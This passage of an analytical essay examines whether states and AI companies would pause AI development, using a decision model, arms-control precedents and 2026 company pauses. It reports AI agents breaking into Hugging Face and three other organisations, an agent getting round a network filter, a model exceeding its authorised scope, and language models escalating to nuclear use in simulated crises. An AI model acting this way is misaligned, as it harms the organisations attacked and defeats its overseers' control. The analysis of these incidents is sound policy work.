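$s$ is the 85 per cent chance of keeping control, and $\ell$ is the state's chance of losing if both race. $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything. $B$ measures how much racing improves the odds against a state that pauses. With $B$ at 1.5, which corresponds to one of the plotted cases, the formula gives these values for the lowest $K$ at which a state should pause alone.

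| State's chance of winning if both race | Winner takes everything | Loser gets 30% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 11.4 |

In a winner-takes-all race, a clear leader should pause alone if it thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning safely would be good. A state with even odds of winning should do so only if it thinks losing control would be about nine times as bad. This contradicts the usual intuition that the leader has the most to lose by stopping.

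The leader's pause may also change what its rival does. If both states estimate $K$ at between 1 and about 3.7, the leader pauses and the rival, which has a 10 per cent chance of winning, keeps racing. If both estimate it at more than about 3.7, the rival also prefers to pause once the leader has. The rival's response, $R$ in the decision rule, would then benefit the leader even without an agreement.

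The model's "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt, though, because a state that pauses can still win. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning if both race still wins about two-thirds of the time if it alone pauses. A state that actually halted would give up more. The 15 per cent risk of disaster also comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely, and the model assumes that both states see the same danger.

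The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited now. It argues that this room is growing, and cites warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without thinking that losing control would be nine times as bad as victory would be good.

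### Giving up one use and keeping the technology

States have often given up particular uses of a general technology, but rarely the technology itself. In 1868 they banned small explosive bullets but kept using other explosives. Lamberth and Scharre think limits on military AI could work the same way, covering only the applications that states find especially dangerous.

The United States, for example, committed itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, without requiring other states to do so. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement was not a treaty and included no inspections.

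Both countries could easily spare automatic launch. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike has time to decide how to respond, so handing the decision to a machine adds little to its security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. The models sometimes escalated suddenly and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These experiments used older models and invented crises, but the results give commanders little reason to hand over control.

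The value of automatic launch, like that of germ weapons, depends on what else a state has, so a weaker state might judge it differently. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to help it retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation could again appeal to states that are losing ground, and they doubt that every nuclear power would respect the limit.

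The promise also still allows extensive use of AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan to connect the armed forces' command systems, in which AI would sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders could decide faster. One of the plan's five priorities is to include nuclear command and communications. A president could therefore make the final decision while software determined much of what he saw beforehand. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably couldn't see limits of this kind.

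Patell and Guest consider a more ambitious limit on use. The United States could keep building powerful AI but commit never to use it to threaten another state's survival. They point to a precedent involving a high-value weapon. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the ability to win a nuclear war. It gave up some military options but kept the arsenal that protected it.

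Rivals would have reason to doubt such a promise, because a penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. New leaders could also break the promise. American landmine policy has changed with almost every president since 2001, and rivals would have much more to fear from a reversal on superintelligence.

So the second premise allows quite a lot of restraint, because a state can need AI and still give up automatic launch. But promises about how AI is used are weak precedents for slowing its development. The United States and China could both keep their word on nuclear launches while building stronger models as fast as they can.

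### Pauses that a state can end

An AI slowdown resembles a nuclear test moratorium more than the destruction of a stockpile. Among the weapons precedents, governments most clearly gave up something they valued when they suspended testing, as the nuclear powers did in 1958 and Gorbachev did in 1985. If valued activities are easier to suspend than to abandon, AI's value is a weaker argument against a six-month delay than against a permanent ban.

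The comparison fails because a rival can gain more ground during a pause in AI than during a pause in nuclear testing. The United States could keep to its moratorium after China tested in 1993 because a few Chinese tests could not close the gap in test data. Measured leads in AI are a matter of months, so a rival that carried on could catch up during a pause, and ending the pause would not restore the lead.

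Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz still think nuclear arms control is the best guide, because it is the longest record of hostile powers building trust when the stakes were high. But most of that record consists of agreements rather than unilateral renunciations, and verifying them depended on physical evidence. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers have no comparable test for what an AI system might do.

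A state can pause alone without inspectors, but it needs them if it wants rivals to believe it and respond. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a rival can soon tell if a state has resumed large tests. A rival can also find a big data centre by satellite, but it can't tell from the images whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A pause is more costly because companies develop AI, and a company that stops may lose customers and staff to competitors, including foreign ones. A government could reduce this loss by paying the same teams to work on safety, as the United States kept its weapons designers employed on stockpile stewardship, but this would cost public money.

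### What AI companies have given up

In 2026 the companies that build frontier AI faced the choice themselves. They differ from states because a pause reduces their sales but doesn't threaten their security, and the law protects them from one another. But rival governments may not distinguish so sharply between companies and states. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power.

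A new version of Anthropic's safety policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the decision rule predicts. A company that is far ahead loses little by stopping, so promising to pause only in that situation requires little sacrifice.

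Later that year both Anthropic and OpenAI did stop some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | The same attack |
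| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| OpenAI | Other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards | An agent had got round a network filter on 20 September |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

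OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The cause of OpenAI's September pause is less certain. The Press Trust of India (2026) traced it to the network filter incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

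These decisions are the best practical support for the reply that an uncontrolled system may not be worth having. Both companies value frontier AI more than almost anything else they own, yet they stopped parts of the work when their systems misbehaved. They seem to have responded more to incidents than to forecasts. That is encouraging if the early accidents are small, but it offers no protection if the first serious one is a disaster.

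It is harder to say that either company gave up something it needed. Customers have good reason to avoid a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have been holding back a defective product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies also had lawsuits, regulation and public anger to fear, and nobody can tell how much each concern mattered without seeing their private papers. The case does show that a company can depend on a technology and still decide that a particular version of it has negative net value. A government could reach the same judgement about a military system that had attacked the wrong target.

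Anthropic's case is also a reason not to read too much into promises. Someone who knew only that the company had dropped its pledge in February might not have expected it to pause anything in August. The old pledge could have required a long and costly halt at some unknown future date, whereas the August pause covered only part of the company's work for several weeks.

After its first pause, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but less than a month later another incident led it to announce a much broader halt. A government that paused AI development for a fixed period could also have to halt it again if the period ended before its engineers had solved the problem.

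A government can learn only a limited amount from pauses this short. Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month lead, so a company or state with that lead could pause for two weeks and remain ahead. Neither company had accepted a fixed six-month pause, which would be longer than the lead.
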